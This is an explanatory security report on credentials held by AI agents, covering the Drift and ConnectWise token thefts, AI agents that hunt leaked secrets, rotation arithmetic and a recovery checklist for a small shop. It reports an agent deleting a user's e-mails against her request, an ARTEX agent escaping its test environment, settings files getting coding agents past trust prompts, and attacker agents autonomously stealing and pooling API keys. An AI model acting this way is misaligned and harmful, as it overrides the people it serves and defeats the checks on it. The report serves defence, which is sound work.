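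The paper's incidents were chosen to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the classes describe what can go wrong but not how often. They are still useful for checking a proposed fix. An access token that expires after an hour limits the damage from over-broad scope, but it is still a bearer credential. Storing a key outside the agent's reach addresses much of the first problem but none of the third.

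Controls inside an agent protect less than they appear to, because content the agent is working on can switch them off. *Agent Authenticator* describes several such attacks on coding agents from 2025 and 2026. In some, settings files in a project got the agent past the prompt that asks whether the user trusts that project. In others, agents escaped the restrictions on where they could write files. An instruction not to delete mail works only while the agent follows it, whereas a mail service that blocks the agent from deleting anything would still do so after a stranger had misled the agent.

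An agent can also ignore such an instruction when nobody is attacking. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X that she had asked OpenClaw to review her e-mails for deletion, but it started deleting them instead. She couldn't get it to stop, so she shut down the computer. Asia Times based its account on her post, which doesn't establish why the agent misread the request.

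Her request worked as a control only if the agent understood and followed it. The agent always had permission to delete mail, so nothing else prevented deletion once it misunderstood her. She was watching, but the shop's owners would be asleep for part of every night, and if their agent ran on a rented server, they couldn't stop it by switching off their own computer.

### When one company holds access to thousands of accounts

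The shop's agent holds credentials for one business. Many companies instead offer a service that connects to their customers' accounts, and they keep every customer's credentials. If somebody breaks into such a company, its standing access to all of those accounts is at risk.

Drift is an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, a sales software company. Customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where companies keep client records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for that access. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the case, describes how attackers used stolen tokens between about 8 and 18 August 2025 to copy large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

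The attackers then searched the copied records for more credentials, including passwords and Amazon cloud keys. Google's researchers think finding credentials was their main purpose. The records included support cases, where customers might well have pasted passwords while asking for help. A token that allowed access to sales records could therefore lead to systems that Drift had never connected to. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens.

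Eight days later, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection. They had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Each token's access limits still applied after the theft, so the attackers could reach only the accounts that users had connected to Drift, not a company's other mailboxes.

ConnectWise's software had broader permissions. The company sells to the outside IT firms that many small businesses hire, and its Cloud Backup service copies those firms' clients' e-mail, files and chats from Microsoft 365. According to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026), an administrator at each client approves the app once, and it can then read and write data without anyone signing in. The same credential works at every client that has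 approved the app, and somebody stole it in October 2026.

Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the campaign to Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group used ARTEX, a free tool in which AI agents carry out penetration tests on their own. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, citing Microsoft's report, states that all of the group's more than 151,000 attempts to guess passwords at eight organizations failed, but that it signed in more than 200 times in under four minutes with four stolen application credentials.

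Access required no second proof of identity. Justin Kohler of the security company SpecterOps explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services* that an application signs in without a user or a device, so there is nobody to send a code to.

The published numbers of victims measure different things. Microsoft counted more than 2,250 organizations where the group tried to sign in. The security company Huntress, which monitors small and medium-sized businesses, confirmed unauthorized access at 162 by 16 October. It later found sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000, including successful sign-ins at over 300. Microsoft cautions that a successful sign-in doesn't prove that the attackers took data. ConnectWise found no evidence that the attackers had reached stored backups, but iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants*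 (2026) reports that the company can't see into its customers' accounts and so can't tell them whether anyone got in.

The attackers used the stolen access to create more access. In one organization, they had a ConnectWise app assign itself the highest administrator role and, within about five minutes, add new credentials to two other trusted apps, one of which belonged to Huntress. The new credentials were valid until 2028, so they would have kept working after ConnectWise canceled the stolen one. In ITPro's *ConnectWise breach*, Huntress describes the same procedure in two organizations, and ConnectWise warns that disabling its apps doesn't undo changes already made. Anything the attackers added has to be found and removed separately.

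Huntress also saw ConnectWise apps give themselves administrator roles in about 50 other organizations. It concluded that this was probably ConnectWise's own automation, because the software signature matched the one that ConnectWise's apps normally use. ConnectWise has not confirmed this. Without clear attribution, even specialists with access to the logs had to infer whether the role changes were routine or part of an attack.

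A shop owner who runs OpenClaw on the shop's own computer avoids this concentration, because a thief who breaks into that computer gets only the shop's credentials. An owner who uses a hosted agent, where one company stores the tokens for thousands of customers, is in much the same position as Drift's customers were.

### The objection that service accounts have always worked this way

Long before AI agents, companies gave programs their own accounts, known as service accounts, often with permissions that never expire and passwords that nobody changes. Backup software, for example, has to read every mailbox to be able to restore them.

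Most of this objection holds. Neither the Drift theft nor the ConnectWise one involved tricking an AI agent that held credentials. Drift was an AI product, but the attackers took its tokens and used them directly, as they would have with any other connected app. The two thefts are good evidence about the risk of giving any software standing access, but they don't show that AI agents make that risk worse.

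Planting new credentials is also an older technique. Microsoft (2025) reported in March that Silk Typhoon, another group of intruders, had added its own passwords to apps that an organization had already approved and then used those apps to collect e-mail. According to Help Net Security's summary of Microsoft's 2025 defense report, applications, scripts and cloud services often have high privileges and weaker protection than people's accounts. Three of the four failure classes (ambient bearer secrets, over-broad scope and missing attribution) apply to ordinary service accounts as well as to agents.

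A backup service with access to a mailbox copies it the same way whatever the messages say, so an attacker who wants to misuse that access has to steal the credential or break into the software. A shop's AI agent reads the messages to decide what to do next, so an attacker may be able to misuse its access by sending it a message. Microsoft made a similar point in its February 2026 guidance on OpenClaw, warning that whoever decides on an agent's action may not be the one who carries it out. It recommends treating OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and keeping it off ordinary work computers.

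Fixed programs, such as Hardy's compiler and the automated check at Nx, can be manipulated too. But in both cases the weakness was in one place, a file name or a title, and once the developers found it, they could change the code so that the text no longer had that effect. Nobody can make the same repair to an agent that answers mail, because its job is to act on what the mail means. An agent may notice a strange request that a script would process, as some AI tools did with the Nx malware, but an attacker can keep trying.

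An agent also tends to combine permissions that a company would normally keep separate. Backup software has access to the mail and a build server has access to the code. A company with an IT department would probably notice if someone proposed a single service account for both, but at the shop, one person connected everything in an afternoon.

An agent's instructions can also change during ordinary work, whereas a script's change only when somebody edits the code. OpenClaw keeps memory and task files that it can update as it goes, and Microsoft warns that an attacker who gets text into them could influence the agent long after the original message, for example by setting up a scheduled task or adding a supposedly trusted source. Microsoft presents this as a plausible chain of events and doesn't describe a particular victim. It also points to Moltbook, a site where agents read and post messages,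 because one malicious post there could reach many agents that check the site on a schedule.

Misuse of the agent's access is also harder to detect. Huntress noticed the ConnectWise intrusion because the backup app was signing in from a commercial hosting company instead of Microsoft's cloud, where it normally runs. When a stranger's e-mail steers the shop's agent, the agent still signs in from its usual computer with its usual password, so checking sign-in locations would reveal nothing unusual. The owners would have to notice that the agent had sent or deleted something it shouldn't have.

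## How quickly a leaked credential is used and how long it keeps working

If a developer working on the shop's website accidentally uploads a settings file containing the owners' credentials to a public GitHub project, the harm depends largely on whether somebody finds the credentials before the owners revoke them. In several cases from 2026, attackers used a credential within seconds or minutes of finding it, but many owners take years to revoke a leaked one or never do.

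### Five minutes from a search to a key vault

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets*, published on 5 November 2026, describes an AI agent that searched public GitHub and found a client secret, which is a password that an application uses to identify itself. The agent used the secret to sign in to Microsoft's identity service as that application. Five minutes after starting its search, it was copying data from Azure Key Vault, where companies store other passwords and keys.

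GitGuardian reports in a sponsored Help Net Security article, *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, that the agent's first requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong version of Azure's interface. About 28 seconds later, without human help, the agent succeeded with the same credentials and the right version. A simple script would probably have stopped at the error.

Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that five minutes is a single observation, not an average. That time is also counted from the start of the search, not from the leak, so the client secret could have been public for a day or for years. The case is evidence of how little time an owner has once an attacker starts looking, but it doesn't measure how long a new leak goes unnoticed.

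Accounts differ on whether the agent in the five-minute theft was running on ARTEX, the penetration testing tool that Storm-0940 used against ConnectWise's customers. Microsoft's summary ties the GitHub searches to ARTEX, and Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) lists the theft among ARTEX attacks. But Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributed this theft to agentic software in general, and concludes that a different tool carried it out. Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, also describes a campaign that used Artex and other frameworks. There is therefore good support for linking ARTEX to the wider campaign, but not to the five-minute theft. Identifying the tool would help credential owners little, because GitGuardian has counted roughly 45 such frameworks, including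 variants.

Other intrusions took longer. Google's researchers saw attackers go from a compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes. The FBI reported that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting a victim to privileged access in under three hours, though its alert summarized earlier reports rather than new incidents. Fast attacks don't always succeed. The security company CrowdStrike reported that one group used ARTEX against more than 200 organizations in 11 days, and confirmed further activity inside nine of them.

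### Eight of nine planted credentials

GitGuardian tested how well a version of the ARTEX agent with no program for detecting credentials could find them in a simulated GitHub repository. Its researchers had hidden nine credentials in settings files, older versions of files and side branches (parallel lines of work within a project). Some prompts told the agent to look for credentials, while others only asked it to assess the repository's security.

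In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine planted credentials. It began looking for credentials within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt didn't mention them. One was an Amazon key that the researchers had added in one upload and deleted in the next. The agent recovered it from the project's history with ordinary Git commands.

The model refused to use the credentials it found, so the test covers only discovery. That refusal offers little protection against a real attacker because, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*, whoever runs ARTEX can choose any model, including one altered to remove its safeguards. The test also used a single simulated repository, but the task needed only commands that developers use every day, so a similar result in a real repository would not be surprising.

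### Ten seconds from theft to first use

Thieves can try to use stolen credentials within seconds, even without an AI agent. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), a security researcher who writes as hrbrmstr describes leaving fake Amazon cloud credentials on decoy web servers. The credentials were canary tokens, which alert their owner when someone tries to use them. Over six days from 29 August, one operator running a script took 53 of them. Within ten seconds of each theft, the operator tried to use the credentials to run Amazon's cheapest generative AI model.

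The script also requested the settings files of AI tools, including Claude and Cursor, so an owner who accidentally puts one in a published web folder could lose the keys in it to someone who has never heard of the business. On the last day, the attempt to use a stolen credential came from a machine that had not contacted the decoys, so blocking the thief's address would not have stopped it.

Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that half of newly installed AI decoys in MadPot, Amazon's decoy network, now receive their first attack within 107 minutes, compared with 19.5 hours two years ago. The fastest attack came after 87 seconds. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) gives the same figures for the first contact, which is a weaker claim because a contact may be only a scan. The figures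 apply to servers that anyone on the internet can reach, such as an agent's control panel left open, and not to a key in a text file on a laptop.

One of Amazon's MadPot decoys posed as an MCP server with a tool that handed out fake cloud credentials. An AI agent chose that tool 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions, tested the credentials within ten seconds and carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. Amazon is moderately confident that no person was directing it. A person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools, and a fixed script could have matched the agent's speed but not worked out how to use them.

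### Stolen AI keys that pay for more theft

AI keys are valuable to these attackers partly because their own agents run on them. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that Amazon found one such campaign. From 3 October 2026, agents running on ARTEX searched for AI applications that were open to the internet, including installations of LiteLLM, a package for connecting programs to models. They extracted the API keys, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool. The agents used keys from this pool to pay for the model requests they needed to keep running.

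ARTEX can switch to another key or provider when one reaches its limit, so it is well suited to using a pool of leaked keys. The victims paid for the large search, which the attacker would normally have to pay for. A key with a low spending limit would have contributed less to the pool.

Amazon learned the details because the agents sent some of their requests to MadPot decoys that imitated model services. The requests contained the agents' working memory, which included records of their targets and instructions. The operators had told the agents to favor companies' live sites over personal projects, and to grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could reach. Amazon says it disrupted the campaign on 5 November.

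The records listed hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautions that the agents did not necessarily break into all of them. Amazon has moderate confidence that groups connected to China were behind the activity, based on evidence such as the language of the prompts and the time zone settings.

GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services in public uploads during 2025, 81% more than the year before. Many of them have probably stopped working, but an agent that tests each one automatically loses little time on those.

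### Most credentials from 2022 still work

GitGuardian has twice retested publicly leaked credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

The share fell by at most about six percentage points in a year. If it kept falling by the same proportion each year, it would take more than seven years to halve.

The 64% covers only credentials that GitGuardian confirmed before their owners revoked them. This excludes the quickest responses, so the 64% is not the share of all leaks that owners ignore. Some of the surviving credentials may belong to abandoned, empty accounts. But a valid login to an empty account can still cost money if a payment card is attached, and an automated search finds an old upload as easily as a new one.

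### Detection time plus revocation time

The exposure window is the time from a credential's leak to its revocation. It has two parts:

exposure window = detection time + revocation time

Suppose the shop's model-provider key leaks, a strange bill arrives 20 days later, and an owner deletes the key 30 minutes after that. The leaked key would have worked for 20 days and 30 minutes. Deleting it twice as fast would have shortened that time by only 15 minutes, while a spending alert on the first day would have shortened it by about 19 days.

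Detection often takes up most of the time that a leaked credential keeps working. METR took three weeks to notice that someone was using its key. WorkOS, which makes tools for software developers, acknowledged in November that it had been slow to detect a breach of an internal sales application. A security researcher's ARTEX agent had escaped from its test environment and got in using a predictable credential meant only for development. WorkOS's monitoring did not flag the bulk copying of data. The researcher deleted the data and came forward, which a thief would not have done.

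Some credentials leak in places that owners rarely check. About 28% of the incidents GitGuardian examined began entirely outside code repositories, in workplace tools such as Slack and Jira. GitHub automatically scans the full history of public repositories for credentials and alerts the owner, but this doesn't catch a password in a chat message.

Decoy credentials can speed up detection because no legitimate user has a reason to touch them. Tracebit, which sells such decoys, reports in *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* that it ran the ARTEX agent 59 times in an Amazon cloud environment. Every run touched a decoy, most within five minutes. Tracebit placed the decoys and chose the environment, so the result may be better than a customer would get. The test also does not show that the alert would arrive before the agent took something real.

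Detection may become harder. Current agents tend to be noisy and leave traces, but in November Google's researchers expected that within three to six months attacks would become stealthier and need no human direction.

Revocation can also take a long time, particularly in companies. GitGuardian warns against handling a leaked credential through a request queue and a weekly slot for changes. If leaks are discovered at random times, the average wait for a weekly slot is three and a half days, about a thousand times as long as the agent in Microsoft's case needed. Companies hesitate to revoke a credential partly because they may not know which programs depend on it. Even so, Microsoft and GitGuardian advise treating any credential in a public repository as compromised and revoking it without waiting for proof of misuse.

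The owner can prevent all misuse only by finishing both steps before the thief first uses the credential. Few people could do that in five minutes, and nobody could in ten seconds. Shortening the window still helps, because an attacker who has a key for one day can usually spend and copy less than one who has it for a month.

### The arithmetic of scheduled rotation

Scheduled rotation replaces a credential at fixed intervals, so it can end an exposure that nobody has detected.

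Suppose the owners replace a key every T days and revoke the old one each time. The key leaks at a random moment in that cycle, and the thief tries it after a delay of a days. The key will have stopped working only if the leak happened in the last a days of the cycle, and the chance of that is a/T. So as long as a is less than T,

chance that the key still works = 1 − a/T

If a is equal to T or longer, the chance is zero.

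| Key replaced every | Thief's delay | Chance that the key still works |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 5 minutes | 0.99996 |
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 0.917 |
| 90 days | 3 weeks | 0.767 |
| 30 days | 3 weeks | 0.300 |

Replacing a key every quarter is almost useless against a thief who acts within five minutes, because the key would still work in about 99,996 of every 100,000 such attempts. An access token that lasts an hour would still work about 92% of the time, though the thief would have less than half an hour left on average.

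The 0.767 chance can also apply to a thief who keeps using a key for three weeks, as METR's attacker did. A 90-day schedule would cut off about 23% of such thieves before the three weeks were up. It would shorten the theft by about two and a half days on average across all such thieves.

A rotation schedule helps most when nobody detects the leak. If a key on a 90-day cycle leaks at a random moment, it keeps working for 45 days on average and never more than 90. A key without a schedule might keep working for years, like most of the 2022 credentials in GitGuardian's data.

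These results assume that the replacement does not leak by the same route. An infostealer still running on the shop's computer can copy the new key as well. A developer who put the old key in a published settings file may put the new one there too. In either case the thief loses access only briefly, and may not notice. A thief may also have created extra credentials, as the ConnectWise attackers did, and rotating the leaked one doesn't remove those.

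Credentials exposed during setup often don't leak at a random moment in the rotation cycle. If the owners create a key on the day the installer comes, a copy the installer makes will work for the full 90 days. The chance that it still works after three weeks is 1, compared with 0.767 for a leak at a random moment. The rotation schedule therefore gives the least protection in this case, unless the owners replace the key as soon as the installer leaves.

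### Is scheduled rotation a false comfort?

The current password guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), SP 800-63B-4, tells services not to require periodic password changes, but to force a change when there is evidence of compromise. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management*, by contrast, sets limits on how long a cryptographic key should remain in use, and suggests one to two years for a private key that proves identity.

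The difference makes sense because people choose passwords, while computers generate keys. Someone who has to change a password every three months may just raise the number at the end. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) studied more than 7,700 university accounts under such a rule. For about 17% of the accounts, they could use an old password to work out a later one in fewer than five guesses. Changing the password on those accounts would have done little to stop a thief who had the old one. A randomly generated key gives no clue to the next one, so replacing it shuts out a thief who has only the old key.

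NIST's password rule covers passwords that people use to log in, and the limits on key lifetimes cover cryptographic keys, so neither document fits the shop's API keys exactly. An API key is random like a cryptographic key, so the argument about predictable replacements doesn't apply. But it is sent with every request, like a password, which gives it more chances to leak than a private key and favors a shorter lifetime. The shop's mailbox password is closer to the case NIST's guideline addresses, although an agent uses it too.

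Critics of scheduled rotation say it gives a false sense of security, and the first row of the table supports them. An organization that replaces every key on time each quarter can still lose its data five minutes after a leak. Rotation also takes effort that could go into detection, and a mistake during rotation can stop a service. Rotating keys by hand creates new copies of the credentials, as setup did.

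Defenders of regular replacement can point to GitGuardian's 64% figure. If the owners had replaced and revoked those credentials even once a year, none would have worked in January 2026. Microsoft advises developers to use managed identities, so that they have no password to store. For applications that can't yet do this, it recommends renewing credentials and limiting how long they last. Regular replacement also gives owners practice. Someone who replaced the shop's Telegram token in March will know in June which program stops without it, and can revoke it sooner in an emergency.

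Critics of scheduled rotation are mostly thinking of a thief who uses a credential the moment it leaks, and they are right that rotation does little to stop one. Defenders are mostly thinking of a thief who finds an old key that everyone else has forgotten, and rotation does help there. An owner who has to choose should set up a spending alert before a rotation schedule, because an alert can reveal a theft on the first day, whereas quarterly rotation leaves a stolen key working for an average of 45 days. But an alert can't detect a thief who only reads, as someone with the shop's mailbox password might. For credentials like that, a time limit may be the only thing that ends the access.

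An expiry date set at the service is more reliable than a reminder because it takes effect even if everyone forgets. The shop's GitHub token has no expiry date. If the owners set its replacement to expire after 90 days, the agent would lose access to the website's code four times a year until somebody supplied a new token. This is probably why many people leave the date blank.

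## Replacing credentials after setup

The shop owners can replace all six credentials as soon as the installer has finished, instead of waiting for an expiry date to end the installer's access. The order matters because a step taken too early can undo a later one. They first remove the installer's access and clean the computer, then list each credential and everything that relies on it. For each one, they create a narrower replacement, enter it themselves and test it, then revoke the old credential and check that the service refuses it. Finally, they look for anything a thief could have added while the old credentials worked.

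### Stop the agent and clean the machine

While malware remains on the shop's computer, the owners "can change passwords all day and still lose the account again", according to *How to recover a hacked Google account*. The May 2026 version of Shai-Hulud deletes the victim's home folder when someone revokes the token it stole, so the malware has to be removed first.

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response*, a guide for people who run the agent, starts with containment. The owner stops the Gateway and sets it to accept connections only from its own machine. They then turn off private messages from risky senders, make the agent answer in group chats only when someone mentions it, and delete any entry that gives everyone access. Stopping the agent keeps it from acting on a stranger's e-mail while the owner changes its credentials.

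The installer may still have access through a remote-control program, a user account on the computer or an entry on the agent's list of approved Telegram users. If an owner linked WhatsApp by scanning a code on the installer's laptop, that laptop is still logged in. OX Security tells users to open Linked Devices in WhatsApp's settings and log out any device they don't recognize. Telegram has a similar list of active sessions.

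By default, OpenClaw writes its log to the computer's temporary folder, which many systems empty when they restart. An owner who suspects misuse should copy the log and the agent's transcripts before rebooting or reinstalling anything. Those files are the best record of what the agent received and what it did in response. They may also contain keys, so the copies need as much protection as the originals.

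Google recommends a virus scan after a suspected break-in and mentions a factory reset as a further option. If the owners have no particular reason to suspect a break-in, a scan is probably enough. After a fake installer or a malicious skill, reinstalling the operating system is safer, because a scanner can miss new malware. In both cases the owners should change their credentials from a device on which the installer never ran, such as one owner's phone.

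### List each credential and what relies on it

Revoking a credential cuts off every program that uses it, including any the owners have forgotten. Help Net Security's GitGuardian-sponsored article *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* advises teams to find out which applications depend on a credential before replacing it. The shop's mailbox password is on both owners' phones and in the agent's settings, and the website may also use it to send order confirmations. If it does and the owners forget to update it, customers will stop getting confirmations, and the owners may not find out for days.

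The list should also show who owns the account behind each credential. If the installer created the Telegram bot from a personal Telegram account, the owners can't revoke its token themselves and should create a new bot. They also couldn't revoke a model key that was included in the installation fee.

A Slack bot token belongs to the app, not to the person who installed it. It stays active whatever happens to user accounts (Ussery, 2026, *Bot and user tokens explained*). If the installer kept a copy of the agent's token, that copy would still work after the business deactivated their Slack account. The business might assume that deactivating the account had also disabled the token.

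The owners should first replace credentials that can create or reset others, because an attacker who still has one can make new credentials as fast as the owners revoke the old ones. Private DevOps' *GitHub credential revocation by token type*, a consultancy's post, recommends this order after an npm attack on 4 August 2026 that collected tokens and private keys. In the shop, the mailbox should be among the first because other services send their password-reset links there.

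### Create a narrower replacement

A new key with the old permissions shuts out the installer but leaves the agent with more access than it needs. The owners can replace the classic GitHub token with a fine-grained one that covers only the website's repository and expires after 90 days, and they can set a spending limit on the new model key. Telegram's tokens have no scopes, so a new one will give the same access as the old one.

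Slack lets an app's owner restrict its tokens to up to ten IP addresses or ranges, so a stolen token would work only from those addresses. The restriction suits an agent on a rented server with a fixed address better than one in a shop whose internet provider occasionally changes its address, because the agent would stop working after each change.

The agent should also have its own access to the mailbox, so that the owners can revoke it without changing their own password. For Google accounts, one option is an app password, a 16-digit passcode for a program that can't use Google's normal login. Google's *Sign in with app passwords* calls these passcodes unnecessary in most cases and recommends "Sign in with Google", which uses OAuth, so the owners can see and limit the access they approve.

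The new credential has to reach the agent by a route the installer never saw. This rules out the message thread where the owners sent the first passwords, any document they shared with the installer, and a remote session that the installer started. Sending it to the agent over Telegram is also unsuitable because that would leave more copies of the credential. An owner can sit at the shop's computer and type the key into OpenClaw's setup prompt.

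### Let the old and new keys overlap

Many services let an account have several keys at once, so the owners can move the agent to a new key before they delete the old one. Suppose they create a new model key at 10:00, enter it at 10:05, confirm at 10:15 that the agent is using it, and delete the old key at 10:20. Both keys work for 20 minutes, and customers notice nothing. If the owners had deleted the old key at 10:00, the agent would have been down for at least five minutes, and longer if somebody had mistyped the new key.

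The overlap also gives a thief 20 more minutes with the old key. The attacker who stole METR's key spent nearly $1,200 an hour on average, so 20 minutes at that rate would cost about $400. Owners who see no sign of misuse can reasonably accept this risk to avoid an outage, but if they see strange charges, they should revoke the key first and let the agent go down. In its instructions for an OpenClaw agent on Slack, ESIIL, an environmental data science lab at the University of Colorado Boulder, tells anyone who finds an exposed token to revoke it first, then generate a new one, update the settings file and restart the service.

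Slack's expiring tokens allow old and new credentials to overlap. An ordinary Slack token never expires, but an app can switch to tokens that last 12 hours and come with a refresh token. According to Slack's *Tokens*, an app can have two active access tokens at a time, so it can fetch the next one early without losing its connection. The switch can't be reversed, according to Slack's *Using token rotation*, so it is worth checking first that the agent can renew its own tokens. Otherwise it will lose access within 12 hours.

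While both the old and new keys work, a test can pass because the agent is still using the old one. OpenClaw can have one model key in an agent's database and a reference to another in its main settings file, and the database copy takes precedence. If the owner changes only the settings file, the agent keeps answering with the old key and stops when that key is deleted. OpenClaw's audit reports this conflict, as well as plain-text copies left in the settings after a credential is moved to separate storage. The provider's usage page, if it lists activity by key, shows more directly which key the agent is using.

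A running agent uses a copy of its credentials held in memory, so editing a file may have no effect until OpenClaw reloads them. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets management*, a reload replaces either all of the credentials or none of them. If OpenClaw can't read one credential reference, the agent therefore keeps using every old credential, including those the owner has correctly replaced.

OpenClaw applies a new control-panel password without a restart if the login method stays the same. It needs a restart if the owner switches from a token to a password or supplies the new value through an environment variable. OpenClaw's incident guide tells owners to change the password saved on every other device that connects to the Gateway, such as a laptop running the OpenClaw app. The next credentials to replace are the chat logins and the model-provider keys.

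### Revoke the old credential and check that it fails

Deleting a key from a file or a repository doesn't revoke it. Only the service that issued the key can do that.

According to *Token expiration and revocation*, GitHub automatically revokes any of its own valid tokens that someone uploads to a public repository. If a developer published the shop's settings file, the GitHub token in it would stop working, but the mailbox password on the next line would still work. Anyone can also report a leaked GitHub token without logging in, and GitHub will revoke it. An owner who finds a former contractor's token in a file can therefore have it revoked, even though it belongs to the contractor's account.

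Revoking a token can also break more than the owner expects. In a Slack app, revoking one token usually cancels the whole authorization, so somebody has to install the app again, unless the app uses tokens that expire after 12 hours, in which case only that token is canceled. GitLab's *Exposure of confidential secret or token Slack bot user OAuth token* warns that the revocation button on a Slack app's settings page makes all of the app's users authorize it again.

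After revoking a credential, an owner should try it again to confirm that it no longer works. GitLab's *GHSA-275c-xpvc-jgfw* (2026), a July security advisory, describes a flaw in how OpenClaw handled the shared secrets it uses to check incoming messages from Slack and the chat app Zalo. Affected versions could still accept the old secret after an owner had loaded a new one, and an owner who tested only the new secret would have missed this.

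An owner can test whether an old password still works by typing it into the mail service's login page. For a Slack token, the `auth.test` request shows whether the token still works. GitHub may also record a token's revocation in the account's security log. If Google access tokens are involved, the owners should repeat the test an hour later, because a mail program that logged in over IMAP with such a token can stay connected after a password change until the token expires.

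### What a new password leaves working

Many people respond to a scare by changing the account password and doing nothing else. The table compares what that does at three services.

| Account | What a password change ends | What can keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Google, personal | Most signed-in sessions; app passwords; app access that includes Gmail | App access limited to calendar, contacts, photos or Drive; devices used to verify a login; some devices with third-party apps; linked home devices |
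| Google, work | App access that includes mail | Programs built on Apps Script (Google's own scripting tool), even if they read mail; app passwords, according to Google's page for administrators; mail sync on the Android phone that made the change |
| GitHub | Logins with the old password | Personal access tokens, SSH keys (private keys for connecting to GitHub), app authorizations and logins in the mobile app |
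| Slack | Logins with the old password | App and bot tokens; open sessions, unless someone ends them; sign-in methods that don't use a password |

According to Google's consumer help page, changing the main password revokes app passwords, but according to its page for administrators of work accounts, the change currently has no effect on them. The two kinds of account may behave differently, or one page may be out of date. The owners can avoid relying on either page by deleting old app passwords by hand. They should also change the main password before creating the agent's new app password, because the change might otherwise disable it.

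The shop's calendar connection is the most likely to keep working unnoticed after the owner replaces the credentials. To end it, the owner has to remove the app in the Google account's settings. As Notebookcheck points out in *Your new Google password does not lock out the old apps*, this stops future access but doesn't delete data the app has already copied, so the owner has to ask the app's provider to delete it.

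GitHub overstates the effect of changing a password when it says in *Preventing unauthorized access* that doing so "prevents any unintended future access to your account and projects", since it goes on to advise users to review their keys and authorized apps as well. GitHub has separate procedures for resetting passwords, tokens and SSH keys, and users have to revoke the mobile app's authorization to sign out of it.

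According to Slack, an administrator who resets everyone's password must also tick a box to sign people out, and members who sign in without a password can still get in. Individual users have a separate button that signs out all their other sessions. None of these steps affects the agent. Slack's *Legacy authentication* explains, for example, that a token from Slack's older login process works until the user revokes it or uninstalls the app.

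An API key is also separate from the account's password, so the owners should assume that the shop's model key still works after a password change unless the provider says otherwise.

### Look for anything a thief added

Anyone who held a credential for an hour may have used it to create another way in, as the attackers did in the ConnectWise and METR cases. The installer had the credentials from the day of installation, so the owners should check everything since then.

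The forwarding settings are the most important thing to check in the mailbox. A rule that copies each message to an outside address keeps working after every password has changed, so whoever set it up can keep reading the mail without logging in again. Google's checklist also covers filters, people with delegated access to the mailbox, the address on outgoing mail, and the phone numbers and devices that can approve a login. The installer may have added a phone number during setup for convenience.

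On GitHub, the owners should look for unfamiliar SSH keys and for deploy keys, which give an outside server access to one repository. A webhook, which notifies an outside address when something happens in a project, could let an attacker intercept new code. An extra e-mail address on the account could let an attacker request a password reset. GitHub also recommends checking the list of collaborators and recent changes to the code, and looking in the security log for any private repository that somebody has made public.

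Replacing a token doesn't always remove keys made with it. When a GitHub organization's owner revokes a member's fine-grained token, any SSH keys created with that token keep working.

OpenClaw recommends checking the agent for recent changes to its network settings, the list of people allowed to message it, its plugins and its permission to run commands outside its normal limits. The `openclaw security audit --deep` command checks for weak settings, and the guide tells owners to resolve every critical finding. Owners should also read the agent's memory and scheduled tasks, because an attacker could have left instructions there that work without a credential.

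If the owners find something they didn't create, they need to remove it and then replace again any credential it could have exposed in the meantime.

### The shop's six credentials in order

In this example the computer is clean, the owners have no sign of misuse, and each account belongs to one of them.

| Order | Action | What breaks | How to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Control-panel password | Set a new one and update every device that connects to the Gateway | Those devices, until somebody enters the new password | The old password fails in a fresh browser window |
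| 2. Mailbox password | Change it, sign out other sessions, then give the agent its own login | Mail on both owners' phones, the agent's mail, and the website's order confirmations if they use the password | The old password fails at the login page, a test e-mail gets a reply, and a test order produces a confirmation |
| 3. GitHub token | Create a fine-grained token for the website's repository, move the agent to it, then delete the classic token | Anything else that used the classic token, such as a tool that publishes the website | The agent can propose a change to the website, and a request with the old token fails |
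| 4. Telegram token | Revoke it through BotFather and enter the new one | Chat with the agent, until it has the new token | The bot answers, and a request with the old token fails |
| 5. Model-provider key | Create a key with a spending limit, let the two overlap, then delete the old key | Nothing, unless another program used the old key | The provider shows activity on the new key, and a request with the old one fails |
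| 6. Calendar refresh token | Remove the app's access in the Google account, then approve it again with a narrower scope | Calendar access, for a few minutes | The agent can see the next appointment, and the account's list shows only the new approval |

The control panel comes first because anyone with its password could use each new credential through the agent. Mail comes next because it receives password-reset links, followed by the GitHub token because of its broad scope. The last three are less urgent in this example, but the model key would move to the top if the model provider's bill were rising.

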